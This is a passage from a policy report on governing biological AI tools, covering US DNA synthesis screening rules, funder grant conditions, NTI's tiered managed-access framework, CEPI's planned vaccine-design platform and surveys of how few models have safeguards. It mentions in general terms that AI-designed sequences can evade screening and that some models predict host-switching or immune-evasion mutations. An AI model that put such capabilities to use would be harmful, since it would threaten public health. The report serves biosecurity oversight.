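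The requirement's status then remained uncertain for a long time. The framework came out of Executive Order 14110, the AI order that the new administration revoked, and Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also highlighted gene synthesis screening. The replacement did not arrive until November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

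Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the screening systems, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The table combines these accounts with Harvard Medical School's summary of NIH's terms.

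| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trusting a supplier | Mostly the supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screening system; the health department lists suppliers |
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides from April 2025, 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
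| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to the authorities |
| Start for NIH grantees | In effect until the new policy fully replaces it | July 13, 2027, for DNA and RNA; October 11, 2027, for synthesizers |

NIH grantees already have to use suppliers that screen, and will have to use government-approved ones from next summer. The penalties resemble those in the gain-of-function policy and include up to five years without federal funding.

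Screening is harder when an AI system has designed the sequence, because a screener that looks for resemblance to known pathogens could miss a protein that does the same damage with a different sequence. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were due to start identifying dangerous sequences by function on October 13, 2026, but eleven days earlier Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, and will test screeners by trying to get past them. NTI wants Congress to authorise tests with AI-designed sequences.

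The duty falls on whoever buys the DNA, so it doesn't affect groups that only train models. It also doesn't bind private buyers. The policy encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to achieve this. A supplier with federal customers may decide to screen everyone, while one that sells only to private customers saves money by not screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined others in signing an open letter that asked lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

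Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about indirect effects. She argues that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to the US market, and that the government could use its own purchasing rules to encourage this. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but these incentives would have less effect on a small supplier that has never sold to an American university.

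### Are there public rules written for AI tools?

Manlangit and colleagues searched for rules that apply before anyone makes a physical product. They examined 14 US and four British instruments, including laws, strategies and agency guidance. None set an enforceable licensing requirement, reporting requirement or restriction that applies when an AI system produces a protein design. Among the US instruments, the rules on DNA synthesis came closest, but they apply only when someone orders the DNA.

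The paper dates from April 2026, three months before the gain-of-function policy. That policy does add a review before laboratory work begins, but only for proposals that plan such work. The paper covers general instruments, not individual calls for proposals, so an agency could have put an AI condition into a particular call for protein design or a biological foundation model. It wouldn't need a new government-wide policy to do that.

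NIH and Wellcome both have rules on AI that concern how people write grant proposals, not biosecurity. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH will not treat an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original idea. An applicant could comply fully with both funders' rules and still say nothing about the misuse of a viral design model.

The four British instruments in the survey are the national biological security strategy, its progress report, the national AI strategy, and a code of practice on cybersecurity. The survey omits UKRI's misuse policy, which applicants for public research grants have to follow. Because UKRI asks about misuse before the research starts, its policy sets a condition before any physical product exists, though the consequences of the policy are uncertain.

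In Britain, by contrast, the group with the animal virus model would have to tell UKRI how someone could misuse the model. UKRI could then add a grant term on releasing the weights, or accept the explanation and ask for nothing more.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* offers advice to both buyers and sellers. The US rule goes further by making the buyer's choice of supplier a condition of the grant.

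The European Union also asks about misuse, in the ethics review for its Horizon Europe research programme. A question about misuse suits software better than the US definitions do because it applies even when a project involves no pathogen. However, it relies on applicants to recognise the risk and on reviewers to notice when an answer is too reassuring. The US approach requires less judgement from both, since it is usually clear from the proposal whether a team plans to build a virus.

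### Should computational work be exempt?

Most computer-based research that meets the government's definition of life sciences has little to do with weapons. Examples include comparing the genomes of crop plants, predicting how a drug binds to its target and tracing how a protein evolved. Fully reviewing such projects would take a lot of time without making anyone safer. The independent body also has 90 days to make each recommendation, which would be awkward for modelling groups because they may train several versions of a model in that time.

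The exemption also seems less risky if the later checks work. Someone still has to turn a harmful computer design into a physical agent, and if a federal grantee does so, both the gain-of-function policy and the rule on buying DNA apply. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes regularly about risky virology and warmly welcomes the new policy, describes work that remains purely computational as "OK" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He also takes the monitoring group as a sign that the government is considering AI.

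Both checks apply to federal grantees, but anyone in the world can use a published model. The government can control what the animal virus group does with its predictions, but not what a stranger does with them. It could most easily influence the release while the group wants funding and hasn't yet published anything, but the current policy doesn't use that opportunity. Once the weights are public, a stronger policy on laboratory work wouldn't restrain someone who never applies for a grant.

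NTI has promised a framework to fill a similar gap in its guidance for funders, but the US government has not promised one.

It is hard to say how many models the exemption affects. Manlangit and colleagues identified a country for 103 of the 361 protein engineering models in a dataset. US institutions accounted for 42 and British ones for 11. Judging by these figures, American rules could reach a large share of developers, but the paper doesn't establish how many of the 42 models had federal funding. The count also omits some influential tools, including ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein design program, and most of the models it includes may be harmless.

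A narrower rule could relieve much of the burden. In 2023 the Institute for Progress asked for limits on tools that people could be expected to use to predict virulence or transmissibility, which would exclude crop genomes and most drug research. Hanke and colleagues' proposed triggers, a capability of concern or sensitive training data, would work similarly. Applicants for federal life science grants already must sign a declaration about gain-of-function research. Funders could also ask them whether the project will build a model to predict or design gain-of-function changes, and whether the team intends to release it. Nearly all applicants would answer no and face no further questions.

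Agencies are still working out how to apply the 2026 policy, so this would be a convenient time to add the question. But NIH probably couldn't add it alone, because the Executive Office of the President has the final say over every agency's implementation plan.

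## Can a funder require that access to a tool be restricted?

A funder can require restricted access by making it a grant deliverable, something the grantee must produce in return for the money, such as a dataset or a final report. In a similar case, a government sponsor told a US national laboratory to restrict access to its detailed AI model of how an epidemic would spread through the American population. Federal agencies now send scenarios to the laboratory, which runs them and briefs the agencies on the results. According to NTI, which interviewed the group behind the model, the instruction spared the group a much harder decision about access, although few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists can't use.

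That arrangement suits a laboratory with permanent staff and a handful of known users, but a university group that builds a protein model may have thousands of users it has never met. Its grant agreement would have to specify who may use the tool, who checks them, whether users receive a copy of the model, and who runs the service after the grant ends. CEPI (2026) reserves the right to require managed access to the tools it funds, but leaves those details open. NTI's voluntary framework for managed access, published in January 2026, covers them in more detail, and NTI expects developers to adapt it.

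### How NTI sorts tools by risk

Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello of NTI wrote the framework after interviewing developers and funders and holding a workshop in September 2025. Sentinel Bio paid for the work. Carter is also a biosecurity consultant at CEPI, and three CEPI staff members contributed, so the framework is not independent of CEPI's own plans.

The developer first asks what a malicious person could do with the tool. NTI lists misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from the risk index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. For example, someone could find changes that would let a virus infect new hosts by using a tool that predicts the properties of pathogens, or find new toxins by using a tool that designs small molecules.

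The developer then considers three factors that can raise the risk level:

- The model learned from new experimental data, or someone tested it against such data, instead of relying on what was already public.
- It can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature.
- It works across a wide range of organisms.

To combine these answers, the developer compares the tool with an example at each of four levels and judges which level fits. NTI gives no formula for this and concedes that nobody has established best practices for assigning the levels. It also concedes that a proper assessment would involve people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they run into difficulty. Most academic developers don't know anyone with that expertise.

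Who gets access depends on both the level and the kind of access offered. A developer can give users the full model or an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
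| 2, low | A broad model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA sequence, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene therapy virus to evade immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to have it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

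Offering an API lowers the entry requirement by one level because the host can notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, question the user and refuse to return a result. Companies already split access this way for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's server, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model's weights.

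NTI's table is strictest, relative to its risk labels, at level 2. NTI calls the risk of a broad, untested model "low" but would let only identified users download it. Only level 1 tools would have open weights. A funder that adopted the table would therefore require some developers to register users of tools it had classed as low-risk.

A release plan must also cover the code and the training data, because anyone with both and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Withholding the weights therefore achieves little if the data are public and training is cheap.

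### What makes a user legitimate

In the lightest check, the developer automatically confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for a connection to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address can establish that connection. Someone from an unfamiliar organisation might instead point to its website or explain how they are connected to it.

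Users who must have a reason for access face a closer identity check, by phone, video call or government identification. The developer also looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. NTI would accept a reasonable explanation from someone who has none of these. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the user should have completed it.

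At the strictest level, the developer checks the project as well. It can ask for grant documents, look for evidence that the user's institution supports or oversees the work, or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Funders could make this easier by confirming which projects they support.

NTI borrowed much of this from DNA suppliers, which are stricter still with customers who order sequences resembling a pathogen or toxin. The suppliers often ask these customers for signed approval from their institution's biosafety officer. It makes some sense to ask less of people who will receive only a design on a computer.

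These checks are better at establishing who somebody is than what they intend to do. They also can't stop an approved user from passing the weights to someone else. NTI proposes a licence that allows sharing only with other legitimate users at level 2 and forbids it at levels 3 and 4, preferably with a signature instead of a click. A developer could also let users work with the weights on a protected server that blocks downloads. This is a much better safeguard than a licence, because legal action against someone who leaked a model doesn't undo the leak.

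### The animal virus model under these rules

The university group in the earlier example has a model that predicts which changes would let an animal virus infect human cells. US policy requires no review if the group works only on computers, but a private funder could still make following NTI's framework a condition of the grant.

The model clearly fits NTI's scenario about new hosts. Its use of public sequences counts towards a lower level, but its coverage of many viruses counts towards a higher one. Level 3 seems about right, though another assessor could defend level 4. At level 3, a virologist in Ghana could use the model through an API after registering with her university email address. To download the weights, she would have to confirm her identity on a call and give a reason.

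If the group later tested its predictions in the laboratory and retrained the model on the results, the model would be close to NTI's example of level 4. A condition that fixed the level on the day of the award would then be too lenient. The funder should require a second assessment shortly before release and hold back part of the payment until it has approved the release plan.

### What NTI wants funders to do

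NTI makes three recommendations to funders of biological AI tools:

1. Offer free or cheap computing to host models whose developers follow appropriate managed access procedures.
2. Pay for new managed access platforms where none exist.
3. Pay for the missing tools and practices, such as standard licences, vetted methods for rating risk, ways of monitoring an API and help with verifying users.

None of these is a grant condition. The first comes closest, because a developer has to manage access to get the free hosting. NTI wants funders and governments to create incentives for wider adoption of managed access later, once there are platforms and tools to support it. This order makes sense, because a funder that demanded managed access from every risky project now would often be asking for something the grantee couldn't provide.

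NTI said in its slides for the April 2025 National Academies workshop that government should fund the platforms, and it named NIH and the National Science Foundation.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

A funder can own the infrastructure and control access itself, instead of relying on grantees to restrict it. CEPI plans to do this with its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform for developing vaccines quickly against a new disease. In *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, CEPI's director of biosecurity, Andrew Hebbeler, compares the platform to "a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers". The platform would also be agentic.

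In *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, Wahome describes a platform that will first learn from hundreds of studies of high-risk viral families, including those of Ebola virus, Lassa virus and the coronaviruses. It should then be able to judge whether a new pathogen could cause a pandemic and propose vaccine designs within days. Parts of it would probably belong near the top of NTI's scale.

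CEPI intends to sort the Engine's data and tools into tiers by dual-use risk and verify users more strictly for the riskier ones. The same tiers will protect human genomes, clinical data and companies' proprietary designs. People who need the full range of data and tools will sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. Biosecurity checks should add less work to the Engine than to a typical academic tool, because CEPI would need many of these controls anyway.

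To decide which safeguards matter most, CEPI has started working with RAND to identify how someone could misuse the Engine. It has also started designing the access rules with Sentinel Bio before the Engine exists. This is the right time, although the misuse scenarios will need revising once there is a system to test.

CEPI sees fair access as a key challenge and wants clear, objective criteria for every tier, set in advance. Participants at a workshop that CEPI and the World Health Organization held in Nairobi in March 2026 emphasised that decisions about trusted users and institutions must depend on context. They also wanted representative, transparent and trusted governance over these decisions. Objective criteria are hard to combine with attention to context. A rule that every user needs a university email address is objective, but it would exclude a competent scientist at a small public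 health laboratory that uses ordinary webmail. Reviewing each case would be fairer to that scientist but slower, which matters in an outbreak.

Verified users still need computing power to use the Engine. Wahome writes that CEPI is working with governments and institutions to set up regional computing hubs, called "AI factories", so that researchers outside the richest countries can use the Engine.

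Most of this is still a plan:

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| Partnership with Sentinel Bio on access rules | Under way |
| Work with RAND on misuse scenarios | Started |
| Governance for fair access | In development |
| Tiered access for users | Planned, with example tiers published |
| Autonomous "biosecurity agent" to monitor use | Planned, and the details may change |
| Regional computing hubs | Planned |
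| The Engine itself | Technical development "just beginning" |

CEPI described the Engine's progress that way after the Nairobi workshop. Its biosecurity plans for the Engine are part of its strategy for 2027 to 2031. Devex reported in February 2026 that CEPI had secured $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion it needed for that strategy. The Engine is therefore a good example of how a funder might design access tiers, but it doesn't yet provide evidence of whether they work.

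### When the funder also demands openness

Many funders require grantees to share what they make, and some of these requirements conflict with managed access. Wellcome's *Open Source Software Grant Condition* (2022) states: "All source code must be licensed under an OSI-compliant licence". OSI is the Open Source Initiative, whose approved licences let anyone use the software for any purpose. The grantee must also put the code in a public repository, supply instructions that let another developer modify it, and archive the latest major version.

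Suppose Wellcome attached this condition to the animal virus project and also wanted access to the model restricted. The group could publish its code and instructions with a small set of harmless sequences, keep the weights on its own server and vet users. This seems to satisfy both demands, because the condition doesn't mention weights.

But Wellcome also requires grantees to release enough data for others to "understand, test, run, and re-use" any software that depends on data. Someone could argue that trained weights count as such data, and that nobody can properly re-use the software without them. The group would be wise to get Wellcome's interpretation in writing before it accepts the grant.

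Wellcome already makes an exception for privacy. If the test data would contain personal information, the grantee must instead provide synthetic data in the same format. Wellcome has no equivalent exception for data or weights that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but it could add one in a sentence.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI* (2025) set a condition that is harder to reconcile with restricted access. The call offered US non-profit institutions time on a cluster of 1,024 advanced chips. Successful applicants "must commit to code and weight sharing" and must release what the project produces to the wider scientific community under open-source licences. The applicant's institution had to agree in advance to the sharing policies, which the call described as non-negotiable.

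The open-source requirement causes no trouble for a level 1 tool. At level 3 or 4, sharing the weights only with vetted users would probably violate it, so the group would need an exemption or another source of computing. Such cases may be rare under this call, which gave priority to models that simulate human and other cells. But large clusters are meant for broad models, and NTI would put at least some of those at level 2, where users must register to download the weights.

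A grantee could build two versions of a tool and restrict access to only one. EvolutionaryScale, for example, offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. A grantee could train the open version without viral sequences. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an article by an academic at the University of Virginia, notes that ESM3 did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Building a second version adds to the cost, and vaccine designers would still have to apply for access to the restricted one.

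Rules on publications are easier to reconcile with restricted access, because a group can publish a paper openly and still restrict its model. If the training data are open too, though, others may be able to rebuild the model. A 2022 White House memorandum told US agencies to require immediate public access to the publications and data they fund by January 1, 2026, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Comply with funder requirements*. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute requires open access to papers and a statement on the availability of data and code, according to Harvard's *Open Access Policy Table by Sponsor*. Such a statement could presumably explain how to apply for access.

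Journals are a further obstacle because most expect authors to release data and tools. Several developers told NTI that they had negotiated with publishers over which parts to release. A paper can be published while access is restricted, as when *Science* published a study on how AI-designed sequences might evade DNA screening, and Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation set up tiered access to its riskier data and tools. A funder could help by telling the journal that the restriction is a term of the grant.

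Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist, told a National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and simply post the tools online. These developers don't need a journal, but a grant condition could still restrain those who have a grant.

### Who pays after the grant ends?

A condition on access has to take effect before release, because nobody can retrieve open weights afterwards. Technical safeguards such as built-in screening or watermarks also depend on managed access, because users may be able to remove them if the developer publishes the whole model.

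A restricted model needs a host for as long as people use it, which could be for many years after a three-year grant ends. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's awards lasted at most a year and included no cash. They could support training a large model, but a group that then wanted to run it behind an API would have to find computers elsewhere.

Smaller organisations told NTI about cloud computing bills and legal fees for licences. One small foundation that shares datasets for training biological AI tools spent significant time and money on its access arrangements, even though it mostly deals with people it already knows and has no formal checks on users. A university laboratory that receives applications from strangers every week would have more work to do. NTI warns that even simple registration could be hard to keep up where staff turnover is high. If the doctoral student who runs the checks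 graduates, applications may sit unanswered, or someone may start approving them all.

A funder that requires managed access should also require the grantee to name a host for the tool after the grant ends, and should pay for the hosting. CEPI says it may fund measures to reduce risk, and it plans to provide the platform for its own Engine. Funders that support many small groups could share a platform, so that each group wouldn't have to write its own licence and vet its own users. The US national laboratories believe they have the computers, lawyers and staff to run one. But some foreign scientists might not want to use a platform run by the US government. One person NTI interviewed also said some researchers may fear funding cuts or intimidation if they reveal what they work on.

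Charging users would cover some of the cost, but it would also exclude the people who can least afford it.

Researchers also have a career reason to resist restricting access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, says that these committees have only recently begun to credit open-source software and that most still wouldn't see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A young scientist who accepted the condition could end up with more work and a weaker case for promotion. Funders can't change a university's promotion rules, but they can count a well-run restricted tool as an achievement when the scientist next applies for a grant.

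### Does restriction slow science and favour rich institutions?

Restricting a model makes it harder for other scientists to find its mistakes, reproduce its results or adapt it to a new problem. NTI acknowledges that tests of users' legitimacy tend to favour people at well-resourced, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For example, an email address from a famous university helps an applicant gain access, and a researcher without a grant can't provide grant documents. Some interviewees wanted flexible criteria, a human reviewer instead of purely automated checks, and free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

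The usual reply is that most tools pose little risk and need no restriction. NTI expects fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, both NTI's framework and the paper that proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would keep the vast majority of biological tools and data open. NTI adds that a free download isn't much use to a laboratory without powerful computers or a programmer who can run the model. A hosted version with a simple interface might reach more people, even if they had to register first.

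This reply is convincing for a tool that predicts protein interactions. It is weaker for the broad models at level 2, which scientists often want to modify, although some APIs let users train a hosted model further on new data. It is weakest for the few tools at the top level, because a model of dangerous viruses may be most valuable to a laboratory in the country where an outbreak starts. Cherian and Hebbeler, in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, promise that scientists in Rwanda will be able to use CEPI-supported tools just as those in Korea or the United States can. To keep that promise in an emergency, CEPI would have to approve users before the outbreak, while there was still time to check applicants individually, for example by telephoning a small laboratory that uses a webmail address.

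## Do the conditions reach academic and startup developers?

Grant conditions could reach many academic developers, because universities build most of the biological AI tools described in published papers. The conditions reach fewer startups, which can raise money from investors instead. Even when a developer accepts a grant, the funder's rules may not cover software, and a safeguard may stop working once people outside the project have the model.

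### How many tools are risky?

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience created the Global Risk Index to find the tools that most need attention. The researchers searched for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, predicting pathogens' properties and designing viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 state-of-the-art ones for closer assessment. They gave each of the 57 a single score based on which of its capabilities someone could misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

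RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber" and needed case-by-case follow-up, while the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Since about half of the tools raised no pressing concern, a funder could reserve its most demanding conditions for a minority of projects.

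Most of the riskiest tools were easy to get. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous, or eight of the 13 Red tools, were fully open source. Availability is part of the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. The 61.5% figure therefore doesn't show that people who build dangerous tools are unusually careless. The more useful finding is that a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities didn't correlate with its accessibility. Developers apparently weren't restricting the more dangerous tools more than the others, and a grant condition could change that decision.

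Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey published in April 2026, covers far more tools in less depth. It describes 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI development, used language models to read most of the papers. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on who could use them. More than half of those were frontier large language models, the general models behind the leading chatbots. Safeguards were documented for 95% of the frontier language models and 1.4% of the rest. Based on Epoch's percentages, about 17 specialized biological models had a documented safeguard, and about six of these were trained on filtered data.

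The true number of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Epoch's staff checked every model that the software had recorded as having safeguards, but they checked those recorded as having none only within a group of 72 "notable" models. Some models, such as one that predicts how well a drug dissolves, hardly need a biosecurity safeguard, so a low figure isn't alarming in itself. But only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, so for most there is no evidence that anyone considered whether a safeguard was necessary.

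The share of models with safeguards has hardly changed. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though it used a different method to choose its sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar figure, 3% of 375 tools. Sentinel Bio, one of the three signatories of the Bio Funders Compact, paid for both of Epoch's surveys.

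### Who builds the leading tools, and who pays?

Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch's database, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies were much more prominent among the 72 notable models, which Epoch picked for reasons such as heavy citation or publication in *Nature* or *Science*. That group includes the frontier language models, so it overstates companies' role in building specialized tools. Epoch has little information on models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use, so its database probably understates companies' share of the whole field.

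It would be most useful to know who paid for the 13 Red tools, but outsiders can't find out because, as Manlangit and colleagues point out, the index doesn't name the 57 tools, probably to avoid giving malicious people a list of the best ones. The table below gives a partial picture, using some well-known tools. It draws mainly on Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, and on developers' announcements, and may omit grants that these sources don't mention. "Not examined" means that the tool's funders could be anyone.

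| Tool | Developer | Support described | Access | Who could set a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, a non-profit, with NVIDIA | Arc's founding donors; NVIDIA's cloud computing | Open weights | Donors or the computing provider |
| RFdiffusion3 | University of Washington | Not examined | Open source | Any research funder involved |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, which Biohub has bought | Company money, now Biohub | API, with a smaller open version | Biohub |
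| Boltz-2 | Researchers at MIT, with the drug discovery company Recursion | Not examined | Openly available | Recursion and any research funder involved |
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic Labs | The company's own data and methods | No outside access to its latest models | Owners and investors |
| AlphaProteo | Google DeepMind | Company money | Selected researchers | Google |
| Octavia | Apriori Bio | CEPI award and venture capital | Not announced | CEPI and investors |

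CEPI introduced its AI conditions only after the award to Apriori, and Biohub's published guidelines don't cover building biological tools. Several of the other tools depend at least partly on company or donor money, which a research council's rules don't apply to. These are prominent tools, though, and a random selection from Epoch's database would include many more university projects.

Development may also be shifting towards industry. Teran describes large investments in biology by AI companies, including Anthropic's purchase of a drug discovery startup, and warns that innovation could move out of universities. She also finds that private datasets are giving companies an advantage. If the best models increasingly depend on data that only a few companies hold, conditions on university grants will apply to a smaller share of those models, even if they still cover most of the tools that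 anyone can download.

### Academics with several sources of money

A university group often combines several grants to build one model, so the strictest funder's condition can apply to the whole model. If one funder requires the group to keep the weights private, the group can't publish them even if its other funders would allow it. But if another funder requires open weights, the group can't satisfy both.

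Mixed funding also makes it easier to avoid a condition. A professor with three grants could say that the funder that set the condition paid for the laboratory experiments and that another paid for the model. Funders can address this by applying the condition to any tool the grant supported even in part, including through a researcher's salary.

Some academic scientists hardly need grants. According to NVIDIA, Arc Institute started in 2021 with $650 million from its founding donors and gives its scientists multiyear funding so that they can concentrate on research instead of writing applications. Such an institute may never have to answer a funder's question about misuse. Its donors could put conditions in their gift agreements, but they would have to think of this themselves, whereas a research council can add a question to a form every applicant already completes. Research that universities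 fund from their own budgets leaves a similar but smaller gap.

Companies that provide computing could also set conditions. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* says that training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with help from NVIDIA's researchers and engineers. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Few academic groups could train a model at this scale without a partner, so a partner such as NVIDIA could require a safety evaluation before training starts.

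Most biological models are much smaller. Among the few for which Epoch could estimate the computing used, the smallest needed roughly one day on a single chip. A doctoral student could rent that much computing for the price of a meal and train a model on public data without applying to anyone. A grant condition can reach this student only through the university. For example, a funder could require the universities it supports to review all their risky biological models, whoever paid for them. The US policy on gain-of-function research already requires institutions to identify laboratory work funded from other sources, but it exempts work done only on computers.

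Funders might reach more of these developers through data. Epoch thinks the availability and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does. A funder that pays for new experiments on dangerous viruses could require the grantee to share the results only with approved users. Developers would then need approval to use the data whether or not they had a grant. This wouldn't restrict data that are already public, such as the Protein Data Bank, which is the most common training source in Epoch's database.

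### Later versions and copies

A grant usually ends long before people stop using and improving the model it funded. Arc's Evo models, for example, changed quickly. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* introduces Evo 1.5, which extends the training of one version of Evo 1 by 50%. Evo 2 followed with a much broader training set. If a funder had attached a condition only to the first model, its more capable successors could have been released with no condition. To cover later versions, a grant agreement would have to extend its safeguards to models built from the funded one and specify for how long.

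About one in five models in Epoch's database were made by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. Of these, 58 started from the protein language model ESM-2. A funder could require the original developer to use a licence that obliges everyone who adapts the model to keep the safeguards. This works reasonably well with known users, who have signed an agreement, but it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person who downloaded open weights.

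Conditions introduced in 2026 also do not cover tools that funders paid for earlier. This gap is limited because the most advanced tools are mostly new. When the index team did its research, more than half of its 57 tools were less than 18 months old. At that pace, conditions on new awards could apply to a good part of the frontier within a few years, although the older open tools would still be available.

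### Startups and their investors

A funder's influence over a startup depends on how much the company needs the grant, since it can also get money from investors, corporate partners and government contracts. Apriori accepted CEPI's terms, but a startup that has just raised $50 million may decline a $1 million grant if the terms would delay its product. The conditions also normally apply only to the funded project, so the company can build other tools without them.

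Investors have more influence over a startup than most grant funders do. They often pay in stages, may sit on the board and can ask for information that a charity wouldn't see. Before investing, a venture capital firm could ask the founders the same questions about misuse that CEPI asks its applicants, and it could make an outside evaluation a condition of the next payment. The firm also has a financial reason to care, since a company whose tool helped someone make a weapon would probably be worth very little. But an investor may decide against an evaluation because it would certainly delay the product to guard against an unlikely event.

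Private funders, including philanthropies and investors, often have "little to no biosecurity safeguards in place", according to NTI. None of the large venture capital firms has joined the Compact. Some may still check privately for misuse before investing, so the list of signatories isn't a good measure of what investors do.

A corporate partner can also restrict a model, usually to protect its own secrets. Boltz, a company that members of the Boltz-2 team later founded, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's proprietary data, and Pfizer has a commercial interest in controlling those models. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, another protein design company, give outsiders no access to their latest models. This weakens the objection that grant conditions miss privately financed developers, because many of these developers already keep their best tools private, so malicious outsiders can't download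 them.

But commercial secrecy is an unreliable substitute for biosecurity, because a company may later decide it would make more money by opening its model or selling access to anyone who pays. Teran found that a growing number of companies sell biological design services through websites and APIs. She also points out that closed models make it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do. A grant funder can ask its grantees for a risk assessment, but it has no standing to ask a company it doesn't fund for one.

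Government contracts could reach some of these companies. Teran cites a White House executive order of November 2025 on AI and biology that requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the federal government. A startup that wanted to train a model on federal data might have to accept security rules, even if it had never applied for a research grant. Rules on handling the data don't necessarily cover the finished model, so the contract would need a separate term on its release.

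When an organization buys a startup, the buyer's policies replace whatever the startup's investors had asked for. EvolutionaryScale now belongs to Biohub, which builds tools and funds other scientists. Biohub could set the same release rules for its own models and its grantees' models, which would be simpler than persuading dozens of investors.

### How quickly coverage shrinks

For a condition to protect a tool, four things have to happen:

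1. The developer takes money from a funder that has biosecurity conditions.
2. The conditions cover work done only on computers.
3. The developer complies.
4. The safeguard still works after release.

Suppose 100 tools are risky enough to need a safeguard. The percentages in this table are invented, and each applies only to the tools left after the previous step.

| Step | Share that pass | Tools left |
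|---|---:|---:|
| Money from a funder with conditions | 40% | 40 |
| Conditions cover computational work | 50% | 20 |
| Developer complies | 80% | 16 |
| Safeguard survives release | 50% | 8 |

No single step looks hopeless, but together they leave only eight protected tools, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Funders would gain least from improving compliance, since even perfect compliance would raise the total only to ten. If all the conditions covered computational work, the total would double from eight to 16. If every safeguard also survived release, it would reach 32. It couldn't go much higher without new funders, since 60 of the developers never took money with conditions attached.

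Mixed funding makes the first step, a funder setting conditions, more likely. If each tool had two funders, and each independently had a 40% chance of setting conditions, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. About 13 tools would then end up with a working safeguard. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a project's funders often come from the same country and have similar rules.

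The second step could be the easiest to improve, because funders can rewrite their own rules. The US exemption for computational research removes many projects at this step, and NTI's guidance for funders has a similar gap. CEPI and Wellcome already include computational research.

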